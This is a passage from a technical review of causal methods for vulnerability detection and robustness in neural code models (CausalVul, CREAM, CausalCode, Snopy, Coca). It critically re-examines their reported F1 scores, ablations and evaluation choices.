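One of the baselines may also be wrong. The table lists CodeBERT at 0.52 on Devign with both perturbations, but its worst score on that test in the perturbation study was 0.33. The other five baselines for the combined perturbation match the earlier results to within 0.01. The 0.52 may have been copied from CodeBERT's result with API calls alone, which is also 0.52. If 0.33 is the right baseline for the same test data, the gain is 0.22 instead of 0.03.

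All the gains on perturbed code have the same ambiguity as those on ordinary code, and it matters more here. No causal score on perturbed Devign reaches 0.63, the F1 from flagging every function. Flagging 28% of functions at random would match UniXcoder's baseline of 0.35, and flagging 75% at random would match its 0.57 with API3. UniXcoder probably did not flag functions at random, but F1 alone cannot rule out that API3 mostly made it flag more of them.

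Rahman and colleagues also plot the probabilities that the detectors assign to vulnerable Devign functions. These are higher with CausalVul than with the baseline, which they interpret as greater confidence in detecting vulnerabilities. But a detector that also raised its probabilities for safe functions would produce the same plots, and they do not publish the same comparison for safe functions.

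The CausalVul paper also counts the perturbed functions that the baseline got wrong and CausalVul got right. On Devign, there were 298 for CodeBERT, 255 for GraphCodeBERT and 368 for UniXcoder, or between 9% and 13% of the test set. On Big-Vul, there were 205, 93 and 130 for the same three models. The counts leave out functions that the baseline got right and CausalVul got wrong. A detector that flagged every function would therefore be credited with every vulnerability the baseline missed, while its false alarms on safe functions that the baseline got right would not be counted.

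Some of the improvement against misleading API calls may come from familiarity with the perturbation. Like the test, API2 and API3 add API calls as dead code, and API3 uses the same kind of frequent spurious calls. API1 adds no such calls. For all three encoders, the Devign score rises from API1 to API2 to API3. Familiarity cannot explain all of the improvement, because API1 alone raised UniXcoder's F1 from 0.35 to 0.45, and the scores do not follow this order on Big-Vul. A fair comparison would include a baseline also trained on code containing such dead code.

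This objection applies less to the results for variable names, at least for Var1, which pairs unmodified training functions. Var1 beat the baseline for every encoder on both datasets, by 0.01 to 0.06. Even so, CodeBERT scored 0.58 on renamed Devign functions, well below its 0.65 on the originals in the same setting. The detector therefore still depends on names, though perhaps less than before.

### Results on the other dataset

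Perturbed tests are artificial, so Rahman and colleagues also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on the other. They left the shared FFmpeg code out of the Big-Vul test set. The table gives the range of F1 over the six settings.

| Encoder | Training data | Test data | Baseline | CausalVul, lowest to highest | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Devign | Big-Vul | 0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | about 0.11 |
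| GraphCodeBERT | Devign | Big-Vul | 0.11 | 0.11 in all six | about 0.11 |
| UniXcoder | Devign | Big-Vul | 0.10 | 0.12 in all six | about 0.11 |
| CodeBERT | Big-Vul | Devign | 0.08 | 0.15–0.18 | about 0.63 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Big-Vul | Devign | 0.10 | 0.10–0.14 | about 0.63 |
| UniXcoder | Big-Vul | Devign | 0.07 | 0.11–0.21 | about 0.63 |

Rahman and colleagues claim improvements of up to 100% for detectors trained on Devign and up to 200% for those trained on Big-Vul. The 200% figure is correct, since UniXcoder's F1 with API3 is three times its baseline. The 100% figure does not match their results, where the best relative gain is 20%, from 0.10 to 0.12, and GraphCodeBERT does not improve. With or without the causal step, all the detectors trained on Devign score about as well on Big-Vul as a program that flags everything.

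In the other direction, the scores are probably low because fewer than 6% of the functions in Big-Vul are vulnerable, so a detector trained on it learns to flag very few. Almost half of the Devign test functions are vulnerable, and the detector misses most of them. If UniXcoder's precision was no worse than guessing, its F1 of 0.21 means it found only about 12% to 14% of the vulnerable functions. Its baseline found about 4%.

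CausalVul therefore found more vulnerable functions, but a detector can do that by flagging more functions, without getting better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. Flagging 4% of Devign functions at random gives an F1 of 0.07, and flagging 14% gives 0.21. Lowering the baseline's threshold until it flagged everything would give 0.63, three times CausalVul's best score. Showing a further benefit would require choosing a suitable threshold for each detector, or comparing how well they rank vulnerable functions above safe ones.

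The adjustment addresses naming habits, but this test changes the projects, the labelling method and the share of vulnerable functions all at once. We therefore cannot tell from a better score which of these changes the detector now handles better.

### Ablations and missing comparisons

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. In the most relevant one, Rahman and colleagues replaced the 40 random functions with only the function under test. They ran this ablation for Var+API on perturbed code and published only plots of predicted probabilities, without F1. With 40 random functions instead of one, the predictions moved towards the correct label for both vulnerable and safe functions. They conclude that the backdoor adjustment helps the model focus on causal features.

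The test changes both the number of draws and their source, so it doesn't measure the effect of averaging alone. The function under test has misleading names and calls, and using it as x' puts them into M as well as r. The 40 random functions come from the unperturbed training set, so they put no deliberately misleading features into M and should do better even if averaging doesn't help. Comparing 40 random functions with one random function would isolate the effect of averaging.

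The other ablation varied the layer from which CausalVul takes M. The table gives F1 on the ordinary Devign test set with Var+API.

| Encoder | Baseline | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.61 | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.616 | 0.617 | 0.636 | 0.657 |
| UniXcoder | 0.64 | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.555 | 0.661 |

CodeBERT's gain hardly depends on the layer. UniXcoder scores 0.07 to 0.09 below its baseline with the first three layers and beats it only with the fourth. GraphCodeBERT also falls below its baseline with the first two layers. On Big-Vul, the choice of layer changes F1 by less than 0.004 for any encoder.

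Rahman and colleagues chose the fourth layer because it gave the best results. The scores for that layer match those in the main experiment to within rounding, so the comparison apparently used the test set. If they also used those test scores to choose the layer, the gains for UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT on Devign are probably too high. They also used 40 draws because that number did best among those they tried, but they don't say on which data.

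The pattern across layers is also hard to explain causally. If spurious features are low-level, the first three layers should encode them too. Neighbouring layers usually carry similar information, so UniXcoder's jump from 0.555 to 0.661 between the third and fourth layers suggests unstable training. More runs could settle this, but the paper reports only averages over three seeds, without their spread.

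Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky seed can make a deep learning model look better. They respond that CausalVul improved results across all datasets and models, and that the difference was statistically significant, with effect sizes from small to large. But the test they describe compares the probabilities the detectors assign to individual functions. With many functions, even a slight difference between two trained detectors can be significant, and that difference might change with another seed. The test therefore does not show that training with CausalVul would reliably beat ordinary training. Rahman and colleagues also note that they used only two datasets and three encoders, and plan to test more.

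The experiments do not compare CausalVul with data augmentation, which would mean giving the training functions random names and retraining the encoder. Rahman and colleagues call this the easy way to reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, but they rejected it because retraining large models takes a long time. That reason is weak for encoders of this size. Coimbra and colleagues report that fully training CodeBERT on Devign takes one hour on two graphics cards, and Fu and Tantithamthavorn needed about seven hours on one card to train on Big-Vul.

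A simpler control would keep CausalVul's two-layer network and train it with r alone. Another would pair each function with a random one of the same label, without any shared or inserted names and calls. If either matched CausalVul, the extra layers or the pairing would explain the gains, and the choice of spurious features would not matter.

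## Subtracting the effect of identifier names: the CREAM experiments

CausalVul averages out the effect of variable names, but names also carry useful information. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) report in *CARBON* that replacing every identifier (a name chosen by a programmer) with a placeholder cuts F1 on function naming by 13.26% in Java and 30.18% in Python. In function naming, a model reads a function's body and generates a name for it, and F1 measures how closely that name matches the real one. Their method keeps the names in the code and tries to subtract only the names' misleading influence. They renamed it CREAM in the version they published at the 2023 International Conference on Software Engineering.

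### Names that help and names that mislead

Gao and colleagues give the example of a Java function that sorts an array called `arr`. A model called NCS correctly names the function "sort". After they rename `arr` to `f`, the model names it "open". They trace this to the many training functions called "open" that use `f` for a file.

Wrong identifier names can hurt a code model's performance more than missing ones. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared original names with placeholders and with names taken from an unrelated function. In one task, CodeBERT had to find the function that matches a description. It was scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right function always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. CodeBERT scored 93.05 with the original names, 72.77 with placeholders and 37.06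 with the unrelated names. In another task, GPT-4o-mini chose between a description of the function and a description of the one that had supplied the wrong names. It chose correctly 98.98% of the time with either original names or placeholders, but 76.11% of the time with wrong names.

How much a name matters also depends on the task. Shen and colleagues tested three language models on 317 variables whose type (number, list and so on) follows from the nearby code. Renaming a variable changed the models' accuracy by about 3 points at most, and sometimes improved it. By contrast, *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a language model that could no longer identify a Minesweeper program without the names, and summarised the code line by line instead.

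When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 to summarise code, training on placeholder code raised its score on misleading names from 11.69 to 14.95 but lowered its score on original code from 22.64 to 20.85. With an equal mix of original and placeholder code, the model scored 22.68 on original code but only 12.34 on misleading names. CREAM is an attempt to improve performance on misleading names without reducing performance on original code.

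### Total and direct effects

CREAM relies on the difference between a total effect and a direct effect, which Gao and colleagues explain with a medicine. The medicine acts on the disease biologically, and it also helps because the patient expects it to. The expectation is therefore a mediator. If x means taking the medicine, x* not taking it, and m and m* the expectations that follow from each, then for an outcome Y:

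```text
Total effect            TE  = Y(x, m)  − Y(x*, m*)
Natural direct effect   NDE = Y(x, m*) − Y(x*, m*)
Total indirect effect   TIE = TE − NDE = Y(x, m) − Y(x, m*)
```

Y(x, m*) is the outcome for a patient who receives the medicine without knowing it. In an invented example, 20% of untreated patients recover, compared with 50% of those treated secretly and 65% of those treated openly. The total effect is 45 percentage points, of which 30 are direct and 15 come from the patients' expectations.

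Direct effects of this kind are usually hard to measure. Pearl shows in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) that data do not generally determine the average natural direct effect without further conditions. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) states that one can rarely think of a real manipulation that would produce a natural direct effect.

CREAM avoids this problem because its causal graph describes a neural network, and the designers of a network can switch off parts of it. In the graph, T is the naming information, F is the rest of the code, K is the knowledge that the model gets from combining them, and R is the model's prediction:

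T → R, F → R, T → K, F → K, K → R

CREAM's graph, unlike CausalVul's, includes neither the true label nor a hidden confounder. Its effects therefore show how a network responds to names, but not why those names correlate with the label.

Gao and colleagues consider T → R harmful, because names alone cannot determine what a program does, and the path through K useful, because the names on it supplement the rest of the code. The method depends on this division, but the graph doesn't guarantee it. K also receives the names, so the network could learn the link between `f` and "open" on that path too.

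### Three inputs and one network

CREAM separates the paths by running the same network on three versions of each function. These runs, called branches, share all their parameters, so the model does not grow.

1. A parser splits the function into its names, t, and the remaining code, f. The complete function is k.
2. The network reads each version separately and gives every possible label a score. This produces Z_t, Z_f and Z_k.
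3. The average of the three scores, Z_r, is the prediction during training. For the first 10% of training, Z_r is just Z_k.
4. The training algorithm reduces the sum of three errors, L_r + L_f + L_t, which measure how well Z_r, Z_f and Z_t each predict the correct label.

Minimizing the error L_t trains the network to predict the label from names alone. Gao and colleagues want the names-only branch to learn the naming bias so they can subtract it later.

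For C code, the parser does not count the name of a called function as an identifier. A call to `malloc` therefore stays in f, and CREAM does not correct for API calls.

The natural direct effect of the names requires scores for an empty f and an empty k. A network cannot read an empty input, so Gao and colleagues assume that it would give every label the same score, u. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much of the direct effect they subtract:

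```text
TE         = (Z_f + Z_k + Z_t)/3 − u
NDE        = (u + u + Z_t)/3 − u
TE − α·NDE = (Z_f + Z_k + (1 − α)·Z_t)/3 + constant
```

The constant is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label scores highest. The final score is therefore

Z_f + Z_k + (1 − α) Z_t

The subtraction amounts to giving the names-only branch less weight. Its share of the average falls from a third to a sixth with α = 0.6, and to zero with α = 1.

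This simplicity comes from averaging the branches. Gao and colleagues adapted their method from *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), which addresses answering questions about pictures. A model for that task may answer that bananas are yellow without using the picture. Earlier methods trained a question-only branch and discarded it when answering. Niu and colleagues objected that this also discards useful context, such as the fact that "what color" calls for a color, and proposed subtraction instead.

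Niu and colleagues combined their branches with a curve that flattens at high scores. Adding the picture therefore raises an answer's score less if the answer scores well from the question alone, so the subtraction can lower its rank. In CREAM, a high names-only score never counts against a label. Full subtraction in CREAM amounts to discarding the names-only branch, the approach Niu and colleagues had wanted to improve on.

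### Results on original and renamed code

Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on function naming, defect detection and code classification. The function-naming data cover six programming languages, and the defect-detection data are the QEMU and FFmpeg functions from Devign. In code classification, the model predicts which of 104 programming problems a C program solves. For the renamed test sets, the researchers replaced each identifier with a random one from the same dataset. The table gives F1 (0 to 100) for function naming, averaged over the languages, and percent accuracy for the other two tasks.

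| Task and model | Original, baseline | Original, CREAM | Renamed, baseline | Renamed, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, CodeNN | 25.66 | 25.76 | 12.19 | 15.73 |
| Naming, NCS | 28.45 | 28.60 | 12.25 | 16.89 |
| Naming, CodeBERT | 40.81 | 40.49 | 17.91 | 26.08 |
| Defects, TextCNN | 58.57 | 59.96 | 54.36 | 55.78 |
| Defects, BiLSTM | 62.08 | 62.34 | 54.90 | 56.55 |
| Defects, Devign's graph network | 55.77 | 56.74 | 52.03 | 53.98 |
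| Defects, CodeBERT | 63.47 | 64.05 | 57.24 | 62.01 |
| Classification, TBCNN | 96.76 | 97.00 | 68.45 | 83.08 |
| Classification, ASTNN | 98.04 | 98.18 | 89.43 | 96.06 |
| Classification, CodeBERT | 97.96 | 98.28 | 95.76 | 97.56 |

CREAM improved every score on renamed code, often by a lot, and barely changed the scores on original code. CodeBERT's average for function naming on original code fell slightly because its scores dropped in JavaScript and Ruby, the two languages with the least training data. Its scores in the other four languages rose.

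CREAM improves function naming on renamed code, but much of the loss from renaming remains. In Python, renaming cut CodeBERT's F1 from 37.64 to 5.05, and CREAM raised it only to 7.29. A model that sees only placeholders can't be misled by names. If the 30.18% loss in Python is a relative figure for a model retrained on placeholders, that model would keep about 70% of its usual F1 on renamed code, whereas CREAM keeps about 19%. Placeholders would then be the better choice for Python code with unreliable names, though not for ordinary code.

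In defect detection, labeling every function safe gives 54.1% accuracy. On renamed code, Devign's graph network scores below that with or without CREAM, and TextCNN scores barely above it. CodeBERT's improvement in accuracy is more substantial, and it cannot come from flagging every function as defective, as a rise in F1 can.

Rahman and colleagues found that random renaming left CodeBERT's F1 on Devign unchanged at 0.61, but in these experiments its accuracy fell by 6 points. The two groups' different renaming tools may explain part of the difference. The choice of metric may explain more, because a model that starts flagging more functions, both vulnerable and safe, can keep the same F1 while its accuracy falls. Random renaming may therefore do more harm than the unchanged F1 indicates.

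Gao and colleagues also ran two attacks that are harsher than random renaming because they search for new names that make the model under test predict wrongly. The first, ALERT, succeeded on 53.97% of defect-detection samples with ordinary CodeBERT and on 24.62% with CREAM. In code classification, its success rate fell from 46.43% to 20.77%. The success rate of the second, MHM, fell from 33.27% to 17.32% on defect detection and from 4.15% to 1.21% on classification.

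### How much the subtraction contributes

An ablation on CodeBERT separates the effect of the branches from that of the subtraction. Setting α to zero keeps all three branches at full weight. The table gives scores on renamed code, and the function-naming scores are for PHP.

| Task | Baseline | Branches, no subtraction | Full CREAM | Share of gain before subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP function naming | 23.43 | 31.26 | 35.80 | 63% |
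| Defect detection | 57.24 | 61.31 | 62.01 | 85% |
| Code classification | 95.76 | 97.18 | 97.56 | 79% |

Most of the gain appears before any subtraction. Niu and colleagues' results on questions about pictures follow a similar pattern. The common answers in their test set differ from those in the training set. With one model, training with extra branches but answering with only the combined branch raised accuracy from 37.1% to 48.3%. Subtraction then raised it to 55.1%.

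The branches probably help because the one that takes f as input never receives the variable names. Renaming the variables therefore doesn't change that branch's scores, so part of the average stays the same.

The results without L_f, the training error for code stripped of names, support this explanation. Scores on renamed code fell to 32.80 for naming, 58.38 for defects and 89.90 for classification, the last well below the ordinary baseline of 95.76. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model needs L_f to capture the naming bias fully. But L_f also gives the network practice on code without names, much as Shen and colleagues did with placeholders.

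The results for L_t are harder to reconcile with the causal account. If the names-only branch has to learn the bias before it can be subtracted, leaving out L_t should make the model less robust. Without L_t, however, scores on renamed code rose from 35.80 to 36.68 for naming and from 97.56 to 98.02 for classification, and fell only for defects, from 62.01 to 61.42. On original code, L_t helped slightly in all three tasks.

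Gao and colleagues acknowledge that CREAM can be seen as an ensemble, which combines several predictions, and that simpler ensembles might also improve the results. They leave that comparison to future work. Testing the f branch alone would show how much robustness comes from ignoring names and how much that reduces accuracy.

The small gains on original code are less certain than the large gains on renamed code. Gao and colleagues ran every model three times and reported only the best result, which hides the variation between runs. CodeBERT's gain of 0.58 points in defect detection amounts to about 16 of 2,732 test functions, and another run might reverse it.

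They also chose α separately for each dataset from five values between 0.4 and 0.8, keeping the one with the best score on renamed code that did not lower the score on original code too much. They mention no validation data for this choice and describe renamed versions only of the test sets, so they probably chose α on the test data. This favours CREAM, since the baselines have no such setting. But it can't explain most of the gain on renamed code, because most of that gain appears even with α at zero.

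### The Bayesian account

Gao and colleagues also explain the subtraction with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a label y given code x is proportional to p(y) p(x | y). With a random split, the share of each label, p(y), is the same in training and testing, but p(x | y) may change. For example, the name `ss` might happen to occur only in vulnerable functions in the training data.

Subtracting from a score is equivalent to multiplying a probability, so CREAM's prediction becomes

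p(y | x) ∝ p(y) p(x | y) β_y,  with β_y = exp(−α Z_t(y) / 3)

The more strongly the names point to a label, the smaller β_y is, and the more CREAM reduces that label's probability.

In an ideal case, where the names and the rest of the code give independent evidence and training fits both Z_t and the average Z_r perfectly, this correction leaves the names with 1 − α/3 of their original weight, or 80% when α = 0.6. If the code favours "sort" over "open" by 2 to 1 and the names favour "open" by 2.2 to 1, an ordinary model favours "open" by 1.1 to 1. CREAM reduces the names' ratio from 2.2 to about 1.9, so it predicts "sort". If the names favoured "open" by 3 to 1, CREAM would still predict "open". Even with α = 1, the names would keep two thirds of their weight, because they also act through K. The subtraction therefore changes only close decisions in this ideal case, which is consistent with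 its modest share of the gains.

The account also assumes that the evidence from names is wrong. The factor β_y reduces this evidence in the same way whether a name is a coincidence, like `ss`, or a real clue, like the parameter name `untrusted_len`. Bayes' rule does not justify subtracting evidence that remains valid in new code, and a single α for a whole dataset cannot separate coincidental names from real clues.

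### Subtraction and backdoor adjustment compared

CREAM and CausalVul require different knowledge and make different assumptions.

| | CREAM | CausalVul |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A parser that separates names from other code, and a value for α | For most settings, lists of names or API calls associated with one label |
| Main assumption | Names mislead through their direct effect and help through K | Names and API calls block every backdoor path, and the network reads them from M |
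| Features covered | Variable names | Selected variable names and API calls |
| Cost of one prediction | Three passes through the full network | One full pass and 40 runs of a small network |

CREAM is easier to apply because nobody has to decide which names are spurious. It also leaves all API calls alone, which avoids the problem of calls that belong to the flaw but would offer no obvious protection against misleading calls in dead code.

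CREAM requires more computation at prediction time. For a model that processes code as text, f and t together contain about as many tokens as the complete function, so the network processes roughly twice as much text as usual. CausalVul's averaging adds little computation, but its prediction for a borderline function can vary between runs, whereas CREAM's prediction is always the same.

A more important difference is that CREAM's correction depends on the names in the function under test, so it can change which of two functions looks more suspicious, which CausalVul's averaging cannot do in the idealised analysis. CREAM's subtraction is therefore better targeted at misleading names, even though most of the improvement in its own ablation comes from the branches.

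The published results don't show which method works better. Both groups tested CodeBERT on the same split of Devign, but Gao and colleagues report accuracy after random renaming, while Rahman and colleagues report F1 after renaming designed to mislead the model.

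## Training on altered code: CausalCode, Snopy and plain data augmentation

CausalVul and CREAM both apply a correction when the model classifies a new function. Another approach is to change the training data so that names no longer predict the label, which leaves less to correct.

### Renaming variables as an experiment

Suppose the company in the worked example edits its 1,000 functions before training a model. It tosses a coin for each function to decide whether a refactoring tool names a variable `myvar` or something else.

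| Written by | With `myvar` | Vulnerable among these | Without `myvar` | Vulnerable among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior developers | 250 | 75 | 250 | 75 |
| Senior developers | 250 | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| Everyone | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

Before the edit, 26% of functions with the name and 14% of those without it were vulnerable. Now both figures are 20%, the same as the backdoor formula gave, but nobody had to know who wrote which function. The coin now determines the name instead of the developer, so the arrow from seniority to the name is gone. Rewriting can therefore stand in for an intervention, even when the confounder is hidden. Rewriting also solves the overlap problem for names.

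Training on renamed code differs from a real experiment because researchers assume the outcome instead of observing it. In a drug trial, they assign the drug and then observe whether each patient recovers. Here they copy the label from the original function to the renamed one, which assumes that names have no effect on the label. That assumption is safe for vulnerability detection as long as the edit preserves the function's behaviour.

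A random name rarely points to either label. That made random renaming a weak test, but it is exactly what one wants in training.

The correlation shrinks more when altered code makes up a larger share of the training data. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure as adding altered examples to the training set and then training the model further. If the company keeps its original functions and adds one randomly renamed copy of each, 23% of the functions with `myvar` are vulnerable, compared with 17% of those without it. With nine renamed copies of each, the figures are 20.6% and 19.4%.

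Placeholders do not dilute the correlation this way, because the added code contains no misleading names. Every function that contains `myvar` is still an original, with its original label. That may be why CodeT5's summaries of code with misleading names barely improved when Shen and colleagues trained it on an equal mix of original and placeholder code.

Other researchers use edits as interventions to check a model's output rather than to train the model. *Measuring Model Alignment for Code Clone Detection Using Causal Interpretation* mutates pairs of methods and records how a clone detector's predictions change. *CIVER* (2026) checks code review comments by comparing how they respond to a targeted repair, an unrelated edit and an edit that preserves behaviour.

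### What rewriting leaves in place

Random renaming breaks only the link between names and labels. A model trained on renamed code can still use the other features that Imgrund and colleagues list, such as coding style and control flow, and may depend on them more once names no longer predict the label. Some methods therefore change more than names. RoPGen, for example, trains models on code whose style has been altered automatically.

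Rewriting code also removes useful clues. *Snopy* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) discusses a flaw in the Linux kernel where a function adds 3 to a length called `uri_len` and stores the result in a single byte. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so when the result is larger, the stored length is too small, and the function reserves too little memory and writes past its end. *Snopy* points out that the name `uri_len` helps identify this flaw, and criticises CausalVul for discouraging the use of names.

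The edits themselves can also become a spurious feature. If researchers alter only the vulnerable functions, or alter them differently from the safe ones, a model can learn to recognise the alteration.

One can also edit only the flaw, as Egea and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. Each function then appears twice with opposite labels, so every feature that the edit doesn't change is equally common in both classes. This has a major advantage over renaming because it balances even features that nobody has thought of. However, the edits must be correct and must not leave a recognisable trace. Egea and colleagues' network may have used such a trace to recognise GPT-4o-mini's edits.

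### CausalCode: edited examples and invariant representations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) present CausalCode in *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models*. The method generates edited "intervention examples" to disrupt spurious correlations, and adds regularisation to the training objective to encourage invariant representations, which stay the same when only spurious features change.

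A standard way to write an objective with both parts, for a function x with label y and an edited version x', is

L = ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(x', y) + λ ‖r(x) − r(x')‖²

Here ℓ is the usual classification error, r is the model's representation, and λ sets the strength of the regularisation. The last term grows as the two representations move apart. Setting λ to zero removes this term and leaves ordinary data augmentation.

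The penalty term can help even when the data still contain a correlation. In the mixed data above, functions with `myvar` were still vulnerable more often, so a model could lower its classification error by learning this. But the penalty only compares x and x', which are the same function with different names, so no difference in seniority can explain a difference between them. The penalty would be useless on its own, because a model could minimize it by giving every function the same representation. The classification errors prevent this.

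Ye and colleagues tested CausalCode with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on defect detection, functionality classification, code translation and code repair. They call it task-agnostic, but the effect of an edit on the correct answer differs between these tasks. In the first two, renaming a variable leaves the correct answer unchanged. In translation and repair, the answer is itself code, and a repaired function should use the same names as the original, so renaming a variable in the input means changing the target output as well. Full invariance to names would be the wrong goal for these two tasks, because the representation would lack the names that the model has to write.

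According to the abstract, which gives no scores, CausalCode outperforms state-of-the-art methods at making both models robust to adversarial attacks, which are edits designed to cause a wrong prediction. How far this result supports the causal part of the method depends on how the competing methods were trained. Comparing CausalCode with a method trained on the same edited functions would isolate the effect of the regularisation, but a method trained on fewer kinds of edit might lose simply because it had seen less variety.

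CausalCode uses "causal" to describe interventions it simulates in the data. Its abstract mentions no adjustment formula or estimate of P(Y | do(X)).

### Snopy: cleaning the data and splitting the graph

Snopy also changes both the data and the objective. Its causal graph has a function F with a causal feature C and a spurious feature S, and both features influence the prediction Y:

F → C → Y, F → S → Y

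Cao and colleagues call F → S → Y a backdoor path, but it isn't one, because it starts with an arrow out of F. S is a mediator between F and Y. The reasoning works if one intervenes on C instead, as in Imgrund and colleagues' graph, which has the same structure.

The first stage, sample denoising, removes irrelevant code from vulnerable training functions:

1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability, and trace the deleted lines back to the commit that introduced them.
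2. Keep the lines that were present when the vulnerability appeared and that the fix deleted.
3. If the fix only added lines, as for 24.19% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul, start from the added lines instead.
4. Follow the flow of data and control from these lines, and keep the statements connected to them.

Fixes are a good source of outside knowledge about which code causes a flaw. But an undiscovered vulnerability has no fix, so Snopy denoises only the training data, and only the vulnerable functions in it. The network learns from fragments labelled vulnerable and complete functions labelled safe, which makes completeness a new spurious feature. If it relied on completeness alone, it would label every test function safe, because those are all complete. It found 79% of the vulnerable functions in the Devign test set, so it must have learned something else.

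The second stage is a network that reads a function as a graph. It gives every node and edge two weights that add up to 1, one for a "causal" part and one for a "spurious" part, and turns each part into a vector, c and s. Cao and colleagues train it with three errors:

```text
L_CE   = average of −log P̂(y | c)
L_unif = average distance of P̂(y | s) from 50/50
L_cau  = average of −log P̂(y | c, s')   over functions and stored s'

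L = L_CE + 0.6 · L_unif + 0.5 · L_cau
```

The vectors s' come from other functions, and a cache stores them so that each c is paired with a wide variety of them. The distance in L_unif is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

L_cau is close to the backdoor formula but does not compute it, because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities P̂(y | c, s') instead of taking the logarithm of their average. If two stored vectors lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the correct label, the average probability is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.69, but L_cau is 1.20. L_cau is never smaller than the error of the averaged probability, so reducing L_cau also lowers the maximum that error can reach. Unlike the formula, L_cau also penalises predictions that change with s'. Cao and colleagues describe no averaging over s' when Snopy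 classifies a new function, so Snopy never outputs an estimate of P(Y | do(C)).

The harder problem is whether c contains the causal features. A name that predicts the label in training belongs in the spurious part, s, but putting it there would raise L_unif because predictions from s would no longer be uniform. Putting it in c lowers L_unif and probably L_CE too. The objective therefore separates informative features from uninformative ones, which leaves the misleading name in c. Only the denoising gives the network evidence about which informative features are part of the flaw.

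### Snopy's results and its contrastive competitor

Cao and colleagues compared Snopy with nine other detectors on Devign, Big-Vul and DiverseVul. They did not include CausalVul or test any detector on renamed or otherwise perturbed code. The best competitor was SVulD, which fine-tunes UniXcoder with contrastive learning to separate functions that look similar but behave differently.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the relative changes Cao and colleagues report. The version without the causal network still trains on denoised data but predicts from an ordinary representation of the whole graph.

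| F1 | Flagging everything | SVulD | Snopy | Snopy, no denoising | Snopy, no causal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | about 0.63 | about 0.60 |
| Big-Vul | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.42 | about 0.33 | about 0.29 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.38 | about 0.32 | about 0.27 |

The weakest of the nine detectors inflate the average improvements of 27% to 86% emphasised in the abstract. The improvements over SVulD are 2.35%, 13.20% and 6.72%. Without denoising, Snopy falls below SVulD on all three datasets. So neither the causal network alone nor denoising alone beats SVulD's contrastive learning.

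Snopy's result on Devign is more convincing than its small F1 gain suggests. Its accuracy was 67.33%, compared with 60.51% for SVulD, so the gain did not come from flagging more functions.

The other two comparisons contain a contradiction. On Big-Vul, Snopy has higher precision than SVulD (38.12% against 33.24%) and higher recall (46.39% against 41.65%). On the same test set, Snopy would then have fewer false alarms and fewer missed vulnerabilities, so its accuracy should also be higher, but Cao and colleagues report a lower one (90.75% against 92.81%). The DiverseVul figures have the same problem, so a single misprint is an unlikely explanation.

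Different test sets could explain Snopy's higher F1. Precision, recall and accuracy together determine the share of test functions that are vulnerable, which on Big-Vul is 7.2% for Snopy and 5.1% for SVulD. If a detector's rates of detection and false alarms stay the same, its F1 rises with that share. At a share of 7.2%, SVulD's F1 would be 0.42, the same as Snopy's. On DiverseVul, the same calculation gives SVulD an F1 of 0.38, so Snopy's advantage disappears there too. Several of the reported figures could also be wrong, in which case it is hard to say which detector is better.

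Cao and colleagues also compared the two detectors on 20 combinations of dataset and type of flaw, and Snopy scored higher on 16. Its largest gain on Big-Vul was for null pointer dereferences, where a program uses an address that points to nothing. Snopy's F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for SVulD. They attribute this to SVulD's difficulty in following how data flows through a function. If they are right, the gain comes from reading code as a graph and has little to do with causal training.

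The ablation of the causal network has a similar limitation. Removing the network also removes the attention weights and the L_unif term, so the drop in F1 does not isolate the effect of pairing c with other functions' s'. Cao and colleagues came closer to measuring this effect by varying the weight of L_cau from 0 to 1. F1 rose until the weight reached about 0.5, so pairing seems to help on ordinary test data, though, as in CausalVul, it may be acting as regularisation.

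### Coca and contrastive training

*Coca* (2024) is by seven of the nine researchers behind Snopy, but it uses causal inference for a different purpose, to explain a detector's predictions. Its Trainer uses contrastive learning to make a detector robust to random perturbations. Its Explainer then uses causal inference to find the statements that were most decisive for a prediction. *Coca* applies both to three detectors that read code as a graph, and reports better detection for all three.

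An explanation of this kind describes how a statement affects the model's output. One can test this by removing the statement and running the model again, which is a real intervention on the network. But a statement can determine the prediction without being part of the flaw, so a good explanation may only reveal a spurious feature.

Contrastive training on renamed copies, like the invariance penalty in the objective above, pulls the representations of two versions of a function together. It also pushes the representations of different functions apart, which prevents collapse even without labels.

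Contrastive learning may have only a small effect on robustness, at least when it is part of pre-training. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested how often adversarial edits mislead models that identify who wrote a program. The attacks succeeded 17.83% of the time against CodeBERT and 17.92% against GraphCodeBERT. For the two versions of ContraBERT, which adds contrastive pre-training to these encoders, the rates were 15.72% and 16.64%.

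Authorship attribution is unusual, though, because a developer's naming habits are real evidence of who wrote the code. Training a model to ignore names would remove a useful feature here, whereas the same training might help a vulnerability detector. The edits alone cannot show which features are spurious, so someone has to decide this for each task.

### What the causal framing adds

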